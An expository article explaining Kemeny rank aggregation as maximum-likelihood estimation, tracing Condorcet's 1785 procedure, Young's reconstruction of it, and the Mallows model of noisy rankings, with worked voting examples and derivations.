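# Kemeny rank aggregation as maximum-likelihood consensus under the Mallows model

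## Rankings, disagreements and likelihood: what the reader needs first

Kemeny rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same candidates into one. Each of n voters ranks m candidates from best to worst, and the method returns the ranking that has the fewest disagreements in total with the votes. A disagreement is a pair of candidates that a voter places in the opposite order. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed this rule in 1959. The ranking it returns is also the one that makes the observed votes most probable, if we assume that a true ranking exists and that voters perceive it with a particular kind of error, which the statistician Colin Mallows described in 1957.

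The voters need not be people. In the Formula 1 championship, each race acts as a voter by ranking the drivers, and the championship table combines these rankings (Grossi, 2021, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*). A candidate can be anything that several sources can rank, such as a job applicant, a plan or a document.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible rankings. With m candidates there are m! = m × (m−1) × … × 1 of them, which is 6 for three candidates, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten.

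### Tastes or judgments

How a combined ranking can be used depends on what the votes are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* mentions a group of friends deciding where to go for dinner. The friends are reporting their tastes, so one who ranks the noodle bar last is not making a mistake. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) opens with the example of jurors in a criminal trial. A juror can be wrong, because the defendant either is guilty or is not.

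Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, extend this contrast to two views of voting in general. In the first, preferences are idiosyncratic, there is no point in modelling where they came from, and the vote serves to find the best compromise for the voters as a whole. In the second, some candidates are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which candidates are better. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls these views "subjective" and "objective", and Singh and de Raaij call the second "epistemic". Perhaps the plainest labels are the compromise reading and the estimation reading.

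A consensus ranking read as an estimate can be false even if every voter agrees with it, whereas one read as a compromise can be unfair or unpopular but not false. Each added voter is one more person to satisfy under the compromise reading, but one more piece of evidence under the estimation reading. With estimation, a large enough group can therefore expect to do better than any of its members if their errors are independent and each of them is right more often than not.

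The same votes could come from either situation, so the ballots alone don't settle which reading applies. Grossi derives the Kemeny rule both ways, once as the ranking closest to the votes and once as the most likely truth, but neither derivation supports the other. If the friends are only reporting what they like to eat, there is no true ranking of restaurants to estimate, so the second derivation gives them no reason to use the Kemeny ranking.

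### Votes and the distance between them

A vote, or base ranking, is one voter's complete ordering of the candidates, meaning that it orders every pair, without ties. The string abc is the vote with a first, b second and c third. A vote is also transitive, so a voter who places a above b and b above c places a above c. The profile is the list of all n votes.

We need a distance to measure how close a ranking is to the votes. The Kendall tau distance, written d, is the number of candidate pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Singh and de Raaij calculate it for the rankings abcd and adcb. Four candidates form six pairs. Both rankings put a above b, c and d, so they agree on three pairs. They disagree on the other three (b and c, b and d, c and d), so the distance is 3.

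There is another way to arrive at this number, which is to count how many swaps of neighbours it takes to turn one ranking into the other. Here three swaps do it:

abcd → abdc → adbc → adcb

The two counts always match. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of that pair and no other, so three reversed pairs need at least three swaps. And whenever two rankings differ, some pair of neighbours in one appears in the opposite order in the other, so swapping them lowers the distance by one. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and reaches its maximum, m(m−1)/2, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, because then they disagree on every pair. For four candidates the maximum is 6, the distance from abcd to dcba.

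The distance between abcd and adcb is 3 out of a possible 6, which is the average for two random rankings of four candidates. Diaconis (1988), in *Metrics on Groups, and Their Statistical Uses*, gives the general formulas. For m candidates, the distance between two random rankings averages m(m−1)/4, half the maximum, with variance m(m−1)(2m+5)/72. With four candidates, the standard deviation is about 1.5.

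Kendall tau is one of several ways to measure the distance between rankings, and others would give different answers. It is named after Maurice Kendall, who popularised it, though Diaconis notes that its history is longer. Cayley's distance allows any two candidates to be swapped, whether or not they are adjacent, so abcd and adcb are only one step apart, by swapping b and d. The discrete distance, which Grossi mentions as possibly the simplest of all, is 1 whenever two rankings differ, so a small difference at the bottom of the list counts as much as a complete reversal. Kendall tau does distinguish small differences from large ones, but it doesn't take account of where in the ranking they occur. Two voters who disagree only about which of two candidates should come first are exactly as far apart as two who disagree only about which of two should come last, which is debatable in an election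 with one post to fill.

### Counting pairs across the whole profile

The pairwise vote matrix lists, for each ordered pair of candidates x and y, the number N(x, y) of voters who place x above y. Each of the n voters orders every pair, so N(x, y) + N(y, x) = n, and half of the matrix determines the rest. The majority margin of a pair is the number of votes for the majority order minus the number for the opposite order. If the majority prefers x to y, the margin is N(x, y) − N(y, x) = 2N(x, y) − n. The margin is never zero when n is odd.

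The matrix contains less information than the profile. Two voters with the votes abc and cba split one to one on every pair, and so do two voters with bca and acb. The two profiles have the same matrix, although they share no votes. Any method that uses only the matrix must therefore give the same result for both.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate by a majority. The Borda count is a rule that scores a candidate by how many candidates stand below it, summed over all votes. The names come from the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who argued in eighteenth-century France about how to pick a winner, but the ideas have older roots. According to Grossi, Ramon Llull already knew the table of pairwise contests in the thirteenth century, and Borda's method appears in the writings of Nicholas of Cusa in the fifteenth. The two criteria can part ways, as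 in an example with 21 voters from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| Voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 3 | abcd |
| 5 | acbd |
| 7 | bdca |
| 6 | cbda |

Candidate *a* has the most first places, 8, but 13 voters rank it last. Candidate *c* beats *a* by 13 to 8, *b* by 11 to 10 and *d* by 14 to 7, so *c* is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 24 for *a*, 44 for *b*, 38 for *c* and 20 for *d*, so *b* wins under the Borda count.

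Both results come from the same matrix. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of its row, so b scores 13 + 10 + 21 = 44 from its votes against a, c and d. Condorcet's criterion uses only who won each contest, and b lost to c by one vote. The Borda count also uses the margin of each contest, and b's unanimous win over d outweighs its narrow loss to c. Philosophers and voting theorists still disagree about which of the two candidates should win.

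### Likelihood, from a coin to a ranking

The estimation reading needs a method for inferring a hidden truth from noisy reports, and the standard one is maximum likelihood. Orloff and Bloom, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, introduce it with a coin of unknown bias p, the probability of heads. In 100 flips the coin lands heads 55 times. For any given p the probability of that result is

C(100, 55) × p⁵⁵ × (1 − p)⁴⁵,

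where C(100, 55) is the number of ways to place 55 heads among 100 flips. This expression, with the data fixed and p allowed to vary, is the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of p under which the observed data are most probable. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 55/p = 45/(1 − p), and so p = 0.55, the share of heads in the data. (Taking the logarithm is a convenience. It turns a product into a sum and leaves the maximum where it was.)

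The principle of maximum likelihood is about as old as Borda's and Condorcet's work on voting. According to Stigler's *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2007), Daniel Bernoulli multiplied the probability densities of separate observations in 1778 and estimated the true value as the one that made the product largest. Ronald Fisher built a general theory on the idea in 1922.

A set of candidates can be ranked in only finitely many ways, so a different coin problem, from MIT OpenCourseWare, is closer to voting. A box holds three coins, whose probabilities p of landing heads are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Someone takes one coin and tosses it 80 times, getting 49 heads and 31 tails. With only three hypotheses, we can compare them directly. The data are about 4.6 times as probable under p = 2/3 as under p = 1/2, and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as probable as under p = 1/3. The exponent 18 is the number of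 heads minus the number of tails. The comparison between the two biased coins depends only on this difference, and each additional head doubles the ratio in favor of p = 2/3.

Grossi moves from tosses to votes with an example of three voters and two candidates. Each voter independently puts the better candidate first with probability 2/3. The votes are ab, ab and ba. If the true order is ab, two voters were right and one was wrong, so these votes have probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. If the true order is ba, only one voter was right, and the probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore ab, the majority's order.

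The number 4/27 is the probability of these votes given that ab is true. Beginners often misread it as the probability that ab is true given these votes, which also depends on a prior, meaning how plausible each order was before anyone voted. If both orders were equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives ab a probability of 2/3. Conitzer and Sandholm note that with equal priors the order with the highest likelihood is also the most probable one, though its likelihood and its probability are still different quantities. With unequal priors, the most probable order may not be the one with the highest likelihood.

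With m ≥ 3 candidates, the hypotheses are the m! possible rankings. Computing their likelihoods requires a noise model, the counterpart of the coin's bias, which gives the probability of every possible vote for each possible true ranking. In the Mallows model, a vote's probability falls by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it ranks in the opposite order from the true ranking. Other noise models can make a different ranking the most likely for the same votes, so the phrase "the most likely ranking" is incomplete unless the model is named.

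### Thirteen voters and a cycle

A small profile is enough to make the problem concrete. This one comes from Peyton Young, the economist who in 1988 connected Kemeny's rule to Condorcet's search for the truth. Thirteen voters rank three candidates:

| Voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 6 | abc |
| 5 | bca |
| 2 | cab |

Each row of the pairwise vote matrix shows how many voters place that candidate above each of the others:

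| | above a | above b | above c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 8 | 6 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 11 |
| **c** | 7 | 2 | – |

The six abc voters and the two cab voters place a above b, a majority of 8 to 5. The abc and bca voters place b above c, 11 to 2. But the bca and cab voters place c above a, 7 to 6. The majority margins are 3, 9 and 1, respectively.

So majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is called a majority cycle. It arises even though each of the thirteen voters has a consistent ranking, because each majority consists of a different set of voters. Only the six abc voters belong to both of the first two majorities, and they are the only voters who oppose the third. Grossi cites a 1953 theorem of McGarvey which implies that any pattern of majority wins and losses, cyclic or not, can arise from some list of consistent votes.

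There is no Condorcet winner, since each candidate loses to one of the others. Candidate a has the most first places, with six, but b has the highest Borda score, with 16 points against 14 for a and 9 for c. Seven of the thirteen voters prefer c to a. Any ranking of the three must contradict at least one pairwise majority. The rankings abc, bca and cab each contradict one, while acb, bac and cba each contradict two.

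## Condorcet's search for the most probable ranking, 1785

Condorcet came across the majority cycle while working on a larger problem. He wanted to know how far people can trust a jury, an assembly or an electorate to decide correctly. His *Essai* of 1785, on the application of analysis to the probability of decisions made by vote, has 304 pages and a 191-page preface, and only a small part of it concerns elections. Barnett (2020) explains in *The French Connection* that, for Condorcet, the correct decision in an election was the candidate who would best serve the common good. Under this estimation reading of voting, votes are evidence about who that candidate is.

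### The assumptions

Condorcet broke each vote down into propositions of the form "a is better than b", one for each pair of candidates. Each proposition is true or false, so one can ask how probable it is. *The Epistemic Approach* (Procaccia, 2021) states the model in modern terms. There is a correct ranking of the candidates, and each voter judges every pair correctly with the same probability p > 1/2. All these judgments are independent, both across pairs and across voters.

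Condorcet assumed that voters have equal insight, do not influence one another, and vote in good faith. Barnett grants that these assumptions may look naive today, but equal insight allowed Condorcet to give every voter the same p. Condorcet did not think real assemblies met these conditions. A later part of the *Essai* deals with unequal voters, influence and bad faith, and he considered that work necessary before anyone could apply the theory.

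Condorcet assumed that voters judge each pair independently, but he also asked each voter for a consistent order, and independent judgments sometimes contradict each other. Suppose the true order is abc and a voter judges each pair correctly with probability p. The voter will rightly prefer a to b and b to c but wrongly prefer c to a with probability p²(1 − p). The opposite cycle has probability p(1 − p)², so the total probability of a contradiction is p(1 − p), or 2/9 when p = 2/3. The votes he collected therefore could not have come from fully independent judgments.

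With two candidates there is only one pair, so this problem does not arise. In this case, by the Condorcet jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With three voters and p = 2/3, the majority is right with probability 20/27, or about 0.74.

Condorcet also had a formula for how much confidence a result deserves once the votes are in. Suppose that s voters favour one order of a pair and t voters favour the other, and that neither order was more plausible beforehand. The probability that the s voters are right is

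pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ / [pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ + (1 − p)ˢpᵗ] = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ˢ⁻ᵗ].

For a given p, the probability that a majority is right depends only on its margin s − t, as with the heads and tails of the biased coins. With p = 0.6 and the profile of 13 voters, the majority for b over c has a margin of 9 and is right with probability 0.97. The margin for a over b is 3, which gives 0.77, and the margin for c over a is 1, which gives 0.60, the same as a single voter. These figures treat each pair separately. But the three majorities form a cycle, so at least one must be wrong, and c over a is the most likely to be wrong.

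### The procedure

Barnett translates the rule that Condorcet gave in the body of the *Essai*. In the notation used here, it has three steps:

1. Each voter ranks all m candidates. The m! rankings are the only opinions free of contradiction.
2. For each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, count the voters on either side.
3. Combine the majority's view of every pair. If the result is a ranking, elect the candidate at its top. If it is contradictory, successively delete the propositions with the smallest majorities, and adopt the opinion that the remaining ones form.

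Condorcet counted how many combinations of majorities are possible. For three candidates there are 8, of which 6 are rankings and 2 are cycles. For four candidates there are 64, and only 24 of them are rankings. For five there are 1,024, and 120 are rankings. (These are counts of conceivable results. How often voters would actually produce a contradictory one is another matter.)

Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004), in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, credit Condorcet with showing that when the majorities form a ranking, it is the most probable one if all voters are equally competent. They count this among the first uses of maximum likelihood.

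The last part of step 3 applies to the 13 voters. Their weakest majority is c over a, by 7 votes to 6. Deleting it leaves a over b and b over c, which give the ranking abc, so a wins. This ranking also reverses the deleted majority, because it places a above c. In a cycle of three candidates, deleting a majority always has the same effect as reversing it, because the other two majorities determine the order of the third pair.

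Condorcet, who had constructed a cycle of his own with 60 voters, took such results as a sign that the voters were uncertain rather than as a disaster. He also pointed out that sufficiently lopsided majorities rule cycles out. With three candidates, a voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three propositions in a cycle, so the three majorities can total at most 2n votes for n voters. In the 13-voter profile they total 8 + 11 + 7 = 26, exactly two per voter. If every majority had to exceed two thirds of the votes, a margin of more than one third, a cycle would require more than 2n votes and so could not occur.

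### Twenty-five voters and four candidates

With four candidates the procedure can fail. Young showed this with an example of 25 voters, for which Procaccia gives the votes on all six pairs. From the strongest majority to the weakest, they are:

| Majority | Votes for | Votes against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over d | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| a over d | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| b over c | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| a over c | 15 | 10 | 5 |
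| d over b | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| b over a | 13 | 12 | 1 |

These majorities are contradictory. For instance, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats b.

Following step 3, we delete the weakest majority, b over a. The cycle remains, so we delete the next weakest, d over b. This breaks the cycle but leaves the ranking incomplete. Both a and b stand above c, and c stands above d, but no remaining majority orders a and b. Neither now has a majority against it, so we can't use the procedure to choose which to elect.

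The trouble comes from the order of the deletions. Every cycle in this profile includes the majority for d over b. If we had deleted only that majority, the other five would have formed the ranking bacd. But the majority for b over a was one vote smaller, so we deleted it first and lost the only direct evidence on which of the two leading candidates is better.

Perhaps Condorcet meant that the weak majorities should be reversed, since this is what deletion amounts to with three candidates. Reversing b over a and then d over b does produce a complete ranking, abcd. To see how well it fits the votes, add up the voters who agree with it on each pair:

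12 + 15 + 17 + 16 + 11 + 18 = 89.

The ranking bacd differs only in placing b before a, an order with 13 supporters instead of 12, so its total is 90. Successive reversal therefore missed a ranking with more support.

No ranking can total more than 90 votes, and bacd reaches that total. A ranking that agreed with all six majorities would total 93, and each majority it contradicts lowers the total by that majority's margin. The majorities for b over c, c over d and d over b form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of them. Their margins are 7, 11 and 3, so every ranking loses at least 3 votes. bacd loses exactly 3 because it contradicts only the majority for d over b.

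### What did Condorcet mean?

Condorcet worked through no example with four or more candidates that would settle how he wanted the deletions done. The British mathematician Isaac Todhunter wrote in 1865 that the *Essai*'s "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel" in his experience of mathematical works. Procaccia and Barnett both quote this remark in connection with the rule for breaking cycles, but Todhunter was complaining about the whole book. He found the mathematics manageable but the wording nearly impenetrable. On elections, he reported that majorities can contradict each other but went no further, because he thought Condorcet's results there had too little value to discuss.

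Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, studied the elections more closely. In *Condorcet's Theoretical Method*, part of a paper he read in 1882, he found the rule for three candidates clear, which was to reject the proposition with the smallest majority. He found the general rule so brief that it was hardly intelligible, and wrote that without examples "it is quite hopeless to find out what Condorcet meant".

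Nanson also noticed that the rule is hard to reconcile with another passage in Condorcet's works, where Condorcet prefers the candidate who beats the most others. If several candidates beat equally many, he prefers the one who wins by a greater majority or loses by a smaller one. Nanson observed that this method can fail to pick a winner even with three candidates. It fails for the 13 voters, where each candidate beats one other. The biggest win is b's, by 9 votes over c, but the smallest loss is a's, by one vote to c. For the 25 voters the method picks a, although b heads the ranking with the most support. Candidates a and b each beat two others, but a has both the bigger win and the smaller loss.

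The preface to the *Essai* contains another version. Barnett translates it as an instruction to take the majorities in turn, from the largest down, and to announce a result as soon as they form one, ignoring the less probable propositions that follow. Condorcet did not explain what to do when the next majority contradicts those already accepted. One natural answer is to skip it, as the modern voting method called ranked pairs does. With the 25 voters, we would accept c over d, a over d, b over c and a over c, skip d over b, and accept b over a. This gives bacd, the ranking with 90 votes.

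Young's reading gives the same ranking here, but by a different principle. He proposed that Condorcet meant us to consider every set of majorities whose reversal would leave a consistent ranking, and to reverse the set with the smallest total margin. For the 25 voters, the total margin is 3 for reversing d over b alone and 4 for reversing both d over b and b over a.

The two principles can give different rankings. Suppose a beats b by 5 votes, b beats both c and d by 7, c and d each beat a by 3, and c beats d by 1. (A profile of 23 voters can produce these margins.) If we take the strongest majorities first, we accept b over c, b over d and a over b, and must then skip c over a and d over a, since either would close a cycle. The result is abcd, which goes against two majorities with a combined margin of 6. Young's reading returns bcda, which moves a from first to last and goes against only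 the majority for a over b, whose margin is 5.

Reversing the lightest set of majorities always yields a ranking with the most supporting pairwise votes, and so the fewest disagreements. The 25 voters cast 25 × 6 = 150 pairwise votes, of which 90 agree with bacd and 60 disagree. Those 60 disagreements are its Kemeny score, and no other ranking has a lower one. Under Young's reading, Condorcet's rule is therefore the same as Kemeny's, and Young proved in 1988 that the ranking it returns is the most probable one under Condorcet's assumptions.

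Young's reading is a reconstruction, and Barnett calls it no more than a plausible hypothesis about what Condorcet intended. It agrees with the one case Condorcet made clear, the cycle of three candidates, and it produces what he said he wanted, the result most likely to be correct. His wording counts against it, though. He wrote of successively deleting propositions, whereas Young's reading involves reversing them and comparing whole sets.

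Urken (2008), in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, calls the *Essai* one of the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Urken finds Young's account of it helpful but limited, because the *Essai* has several aims, including preventing both wrong decisions and failures to reach a decision.

The preface also poses a difficulty for Young's reading. Right after the instruction to start with the largest majorities, Condorcet conceded that the outcome might differ from the result least liable to error. He defended the rule instead because it avoids adopting the least probable propositions and does less injustice between the candidates when they are compared two by two. He would have had no reason to make that concession if he had had Young's rule in mind.

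## Mallows's model of noisy rankings, 1957

Condorcet assumed that voters judge each pair of alternatives independently, but he accepted only consistent rankings as votes. Independent judgments can form a cycle, so a model of votes must also specify what a voter reports when this happens.

In the simplest account, which Marden (2017) gives in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, a judge compares all the pairs and checks whether the results form a ranking. If they don't, the judge discards them all and repeats the comparisons until they do. Statisticians call this the Babington Smith model, in Marden's words "because allegedly it appears" in Babington Smith's 1950 contribution to the discussion of another author's paper.

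In its general form, this model has a separate probability for each pair, so ten candidates require 45 probabilities. These need not be consistent with each other. Marden points out that a judge could prefer the first candidate to the second with probability 0.9 and the second to the third with probability 0.95, but the first to the third with probability only 0.1. Colin Mallows's 1957 paper, *Non-null ranking models*, made the model manageable. (The null model is the one in which all rankings are equally likely.) In his best-known special case, there is a central ranking, and each comparison agrees with it with the same probability p, whichever pair the judge is comparing.

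### From comparisons to a formula

Let M = m(m − 1)/2 be the number of pairs, and let p be greater than 1/2. A judge who goes through all the pairs once arrives at a particular vote only if every comparison comes out as it does in that vote. If the vote is at Kendall tau distance d from the central ranking, this takes d wrong comparisons and M − d correct ones. They are independent, so the probability is

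pᴹ⁻ᵈ(1 − p)ᵈ = pᴹφᵈ, where φ = (1 − p)/p.

The dispersion φ is the odds that a judge gets a comparison wrong. A judge who is right two times in three makes one error for every two correct comparisons, so φ = 0.5.

The probability that one pass produces a ranking of any kind is the sum of these terms over all m! rankings. It equals pᴹZ, where Z is the sum of φᵈ over the rankings. A judge who gets a cycle starts again under the same conditions, so the failed passes don't favor one ranking over another. The probability of each vote is therefore its share of the successful passes:

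P(vote) = pᴹφᵈ / (pᴹZ) = φᵈ / Z.

This is the Mallows model. The factor pᴹ cancels because every vote orders the same number of pairs. *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) gives the same derivation but defines p as the chance of an error, so φ = p/(1 − p).

Suppose the central ranking is abc and φ = 0.5. One ranking is at distance 0, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so

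Z = 1 + 2(0.5) + 2(0.25) + 0.125 = 2.625.

Dividing each φᵈ by Z gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The columns on either side give the probabilities for φ = 0.1, where Z = 1.221, and for φ = 0.9, where Z = 5.149.

| Vote | Distance from abc | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 0.819 | 0.381 | 0.194 |
| acb | 1 | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| bac | 1 | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.175 |
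| bca | 2 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| cab | 2 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| cba | 3 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.142 |

Each further disagreement with the central ranking multiplies a vote's probability by φ. At φ = 0.1, more than four in five voters report the central ranking exactly. At φ = 0.9, a voter gets a single comparison right with probability only 0.526, and the complete reversal cba is almost three quarters as likely as abc, so one vote is very weak evidence about the central ranking.

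The spread parameter θ = −ln φ is equivalent to φ, since φᵈ = e^(−θd). The three columns have θ = 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11. At θ = 0 every ranking has probability 1/m!, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, as Lu and Boutilier note. As θ → ∞, φ goes to 0 and the probability that a vote matches the central ranking goes to 1.

For any θ above 0, the central ranking is the single most likely vote, but it may still be rare. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, Z is about 296, so only about one voter in 296 reports the central ranking exactly.

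### Mallows's other model and its θ

The letter θ can cause confusion, because Mallows used it for something else. He started from a family with two parameters. In Marden's notation, a judge correctly orders the candidates in places i and j of the central ranking (with i above j) with probability

½[1 + tanh((j − i) ln θ + ln φ)].

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With θ = 1 the gap j − i drops out, every pair has the same chance, and we are back with the model derived above, which statisticians call Mallows's φ model. (Even φ has changed its meaning a little. In this formula φ² is the odds of a correct comparison, so φ is above 1 when judges are better than chance.)

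Setting φ = 1 instead gives Mallows's θ model, in which the judge's comparisons are more reliable the further apart the two candidates are. The probability of a vote then depends on Spearman's distance, which is calculated by squaring the number of places each candidate has moved and adding the results.

The rankings adcb and dabc each have three disagreements with abcd, so the φ model makes them equally likely. In adcb, two candidates move two places each, for a Spearman distance of 2² + 2² = 8. In dabc, one candidate moves three places and the other three move one place each, for a distance of 3² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 12. The θ model therefore makes dabc, which puts the worst candidate first, less likely than adcb.

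The symbol θ has two meanings in the literature that are easy to confuse. *Mallows Ranking Models* (Tang, 2019) defines both the θ model and the φ model, then uses θ for the spread parameter of the φ model, which is different from the θ of the θ model. Lu and Boutilier write λ for this spread parameter. From here on, "the Mallows model" means the φ model, and θ means its spread parameter, −ln φ.

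### Building a vote by insertion

Summing Z term by term is easy for the six rankings of three candidates, but ten candidates have millions of rankings. Z also has a simple product form, which avoids the long sum. For three candidates, Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²), which is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625 when φ = 0.5.

We can build any vote by inserting the candidates one at a time, in the order of the central ranking. When we insert the i-th candidate, the i − 1 candidates already in place all rank above it in the central ranking. Placing it at the bottom therefore creates no disagreements, and each candidate we place it above adds one. The i-th candidate thus adds rᵢ disagreements, where rᵢ is between 0 and i − 1. Later insertions don't change the order of the candidates already in place, so the finished vote is at distance r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ from the central ranking.

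Every vote comes from exactly one sequence of such choices, and any choice at one step can go with any choice at another. The sum of φᵈ over all votes therefore splits into one factor per candidate:

Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹).

In product notation, Z = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵐ (1 + φ + … + φⁱ⁻¹). When φ is below 1, the i-th factor equals (1 − φⁱ)/(1 − φ). When φ = 1, the i-th factor is i, so Z is m!, the number of rankings.

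The same steps can generate random votes. The i-th candidate passes r others with probability φʳ/(1 + φ + … + φⁱ⁻¹), regardless of the order of the candidates already in place. The product of these probabilities over all the candidates is φᵈ/Z, the vote's probability under the model.

For example, take the central ranking abcd with φ = 0.5. The vote adcb arises as follows:

1. Candidate a goes in first, with probability 1.
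2. Candidate b stays below a, with probability 1/1.5 = 0.667.
3. Candidate c passes b, with probability 0.5/1.75 = 0.286. The vote is now acb.
4. Candidate d passes b and c, with probability 0.25/1.875 = 0.133. The vote is now adcb.

The product is 0.025. The formula gives the same number, since the distance is 3 and 0.5³/4.92 = 0.025.

Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter (2004) named this procedure in *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* and treated the Mallows model as a special case of it. Other insertion probabilities give other models. According to Bhatnagar and Peled (2013), in *Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation*, Mallows already knew the procedure. They compare it to putting folders into a drawer one by one, each at a random position.

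Insertion is also far more practical than starting again after every cycle. At φ = 0.5, a pass through all the comparisons yields a ranking with probability 0.78 for three candidates and 0.43 for four. For ten candidates, only about one pass in 284,000 yields a ranking, while insertion always produces one in ten steps. Lu and Boutilier show that insertion's expected running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates unless φ is close to 1.

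Marden describes another way to derive the same distribution, from work by Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci in the 1980s. The voter fills the ranking one place at a time from the top, and at each stage passes over r better candidates with probability proportional to φʳ. For the vote adcb, the voter passes over none, then two (b and c), then one (b), which again makes three disagreements.

A voter who inserts candidates into a list, or who picks favorites from the top, can produce votes with the same probabilities as a voter who repeats comparisons until the cycles disappear. The model therefore doesn't require voters to make repeated comparisons, and you can't tell from the votes alone which procedure they followed.

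When the ranking is filled from the top, the best candidate comes first if nobody is passed over at the first stage, which has probability 1/(1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹). At φ = 0.5, this probability is 0.571 for three candidates and 0.5005 for ten. It never falls below 1 − φ, however many candidates there are.

### How often a vote gets a pair right

The judge in the Babington Smith scheme gets each comparison right with probability p = 1/(1 + φ). A vote from the Mallows model orders two candidates correctly with this same probability only if they are neighbors in the central ranking. For all other pairs the probability is higher.

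The table for φ = 0.5 shows this. The votes that place a above b are abc, acb and cab, and their probabilities add up to 0.667, which is 1/(1 + φ). The probability of placing b above c is the same. But the votes that place a above c are abc, acb and bac, and their probabilities add up to 0.762.

The difference comes from discarding the cycles. With p = 2/3, 27 passes through the three comparisons put a above c 18 times on average and c above a 9 times. Four of the 27 produce the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and two produce the opposite cycle. Discarding all six removes four passes with c above a but only two with a above c. That leaves 16 correct passes and 5 wrong ones, and 16/21 = 0.762. For a and b, four of the six discarded passes are correct and two are wrong. This leaves 14 correct and 7 wrong, which is still two to one.

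Marden warns that in the general Babington Smith model, the probability for a pair applies when the judge compares only those two items, but not when the judge has produced a full ranking. Neighboring items in the Mallows model are an exception.

Insertion gives the exact probability that a vote ranks one candidate above another. Suppose y is k places below x in the central ranking. The candidates below y are inserted after y, so they can't affect the order of x and y. We can also build a vote from the other end, starting with the worst candidate and inserting each new one at the top, from where it can move down. The candidates above x are then inserted last, so they can't affect the order either. The probability therefore depends only on the k + 1 candidates from x down to y in the central ranking.

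Now suppose that all of them except y are in place. The number of candidates standing above x is s with probability proportional to φˢ, where s runs from 0 to k − 1. Then y arrives at the bottom and passes r candidates with probability proportional to φʳ, where r runs from 0 to k. There are k − 1 − s candidates below x, so y stays below x exactly when r + s is at most k − 1. The numbers r and s can add up to t in t + 1 ways, so the chance of the correct order is

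(1 + 2φ + 3φ² + … + kφᵏ⁻¹) / [(1 + φ + … + φᵏ⁻¹)(1 + φ + … + φᵏ)].

*Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) credits this ratio to Mallows's original paper. For φ below 1 it simplifies to

(k + 1)/(1 − φᵏ⁺¹) − k/(1 − φᵏ).

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give an equivalent formula, although their k is one larger because it counts both candidates and everyone between them. The total number of candidates doesn't appear in it. Some values are:

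| Places apart | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.762 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.561 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.934 | 0.596 |
| 9 | above 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.661 |

Mistaking 1/(1 + φ) for the chance on every pair can lead to large errors. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, we would expect a vote to get a third of its 45 pairs wrong, or 15 pairs. The true average follows from a formula that Boehmer and colleagues take from Persi Diaconis and Arun Ram. For φ below 1, the expected distance between a vote and the central ranking is

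mφ/(1 − φ) − Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ),

which comes to 7.3 here, less than half as many.

In the finished votes, a voter is less likely to reverse the best and worst candidates than two neighboring ones. At φ = 0.5, a voter ranking ten candidates puts the worst above the best less than one time in a hundred. This partly answers the objection that the model seems unrealistic because, in the raw comparisons, a judge confuses the best candidate with the worst as easily as two neighbors.

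When the number of candidates, m, is large, finished votes differ extremely from raw comparisons. Braverman and Mossel (2009) compare the two in *Sorting from Noisy Information* and show that the probability of getting no cycle shrinks exponentially in m², so the votes represent a tiny and very unusual selection of the possible passes. The probability that the best candidate comes first in a vote stays above a fixed level as m grows, while the probability that it wins the most contests in the raw comparisons falls towards zero, roughly like 1/√m.

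### How far a candidate strays

A vote can have many disagreements with the central ranking without moving any one candidate far. Bhatnagar and Peled prove that, for any candidate and any whole number t of at least 1,

P(the candidate is t or more places from its central position) ≤ 2φᵗ.

The proof again builds the vote by insertion. The i-th candidate enters a vote that has i − 1 others in it and passes r of them, so it lands in place i − r. Later arrivals can push it down but never up. To finish t or more places too high, it must have passed at least t candidates when it entered, which has probability at most φᵗ. If we build the vote from the bottom instead, the same argument shows that the candidate finishes t or more places too low with probability at most φᵗ. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

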